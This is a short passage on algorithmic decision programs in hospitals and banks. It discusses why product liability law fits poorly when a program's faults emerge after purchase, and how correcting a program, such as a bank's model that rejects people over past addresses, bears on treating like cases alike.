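Product liability law is poorly suited to such cases because, as Hilbert points out, it assumes that a defect exists when the product leaves the manufacturer. But a fixed program may become harmful later because the hospital's patients change, and a learning program may develop a fault it did not have when the hospital bought it. Hilbert thinks his framework could clarify who has to watch for these failures and respond to them.

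Correcting a program also means treating identical people differently before and after the change, which seems to conflict with the argument from precedent. The conflict is smaller if the hospital uses the corrected program for new decisions at once but lets patients already receiving extra care finish their treatment. The reason for the change matters too. A bank could reasonably hold small accuracy improvements for one announced update a year, but once it knows that its program is rejecting people because of where they used to live, it should correct the program without waiting for that update.
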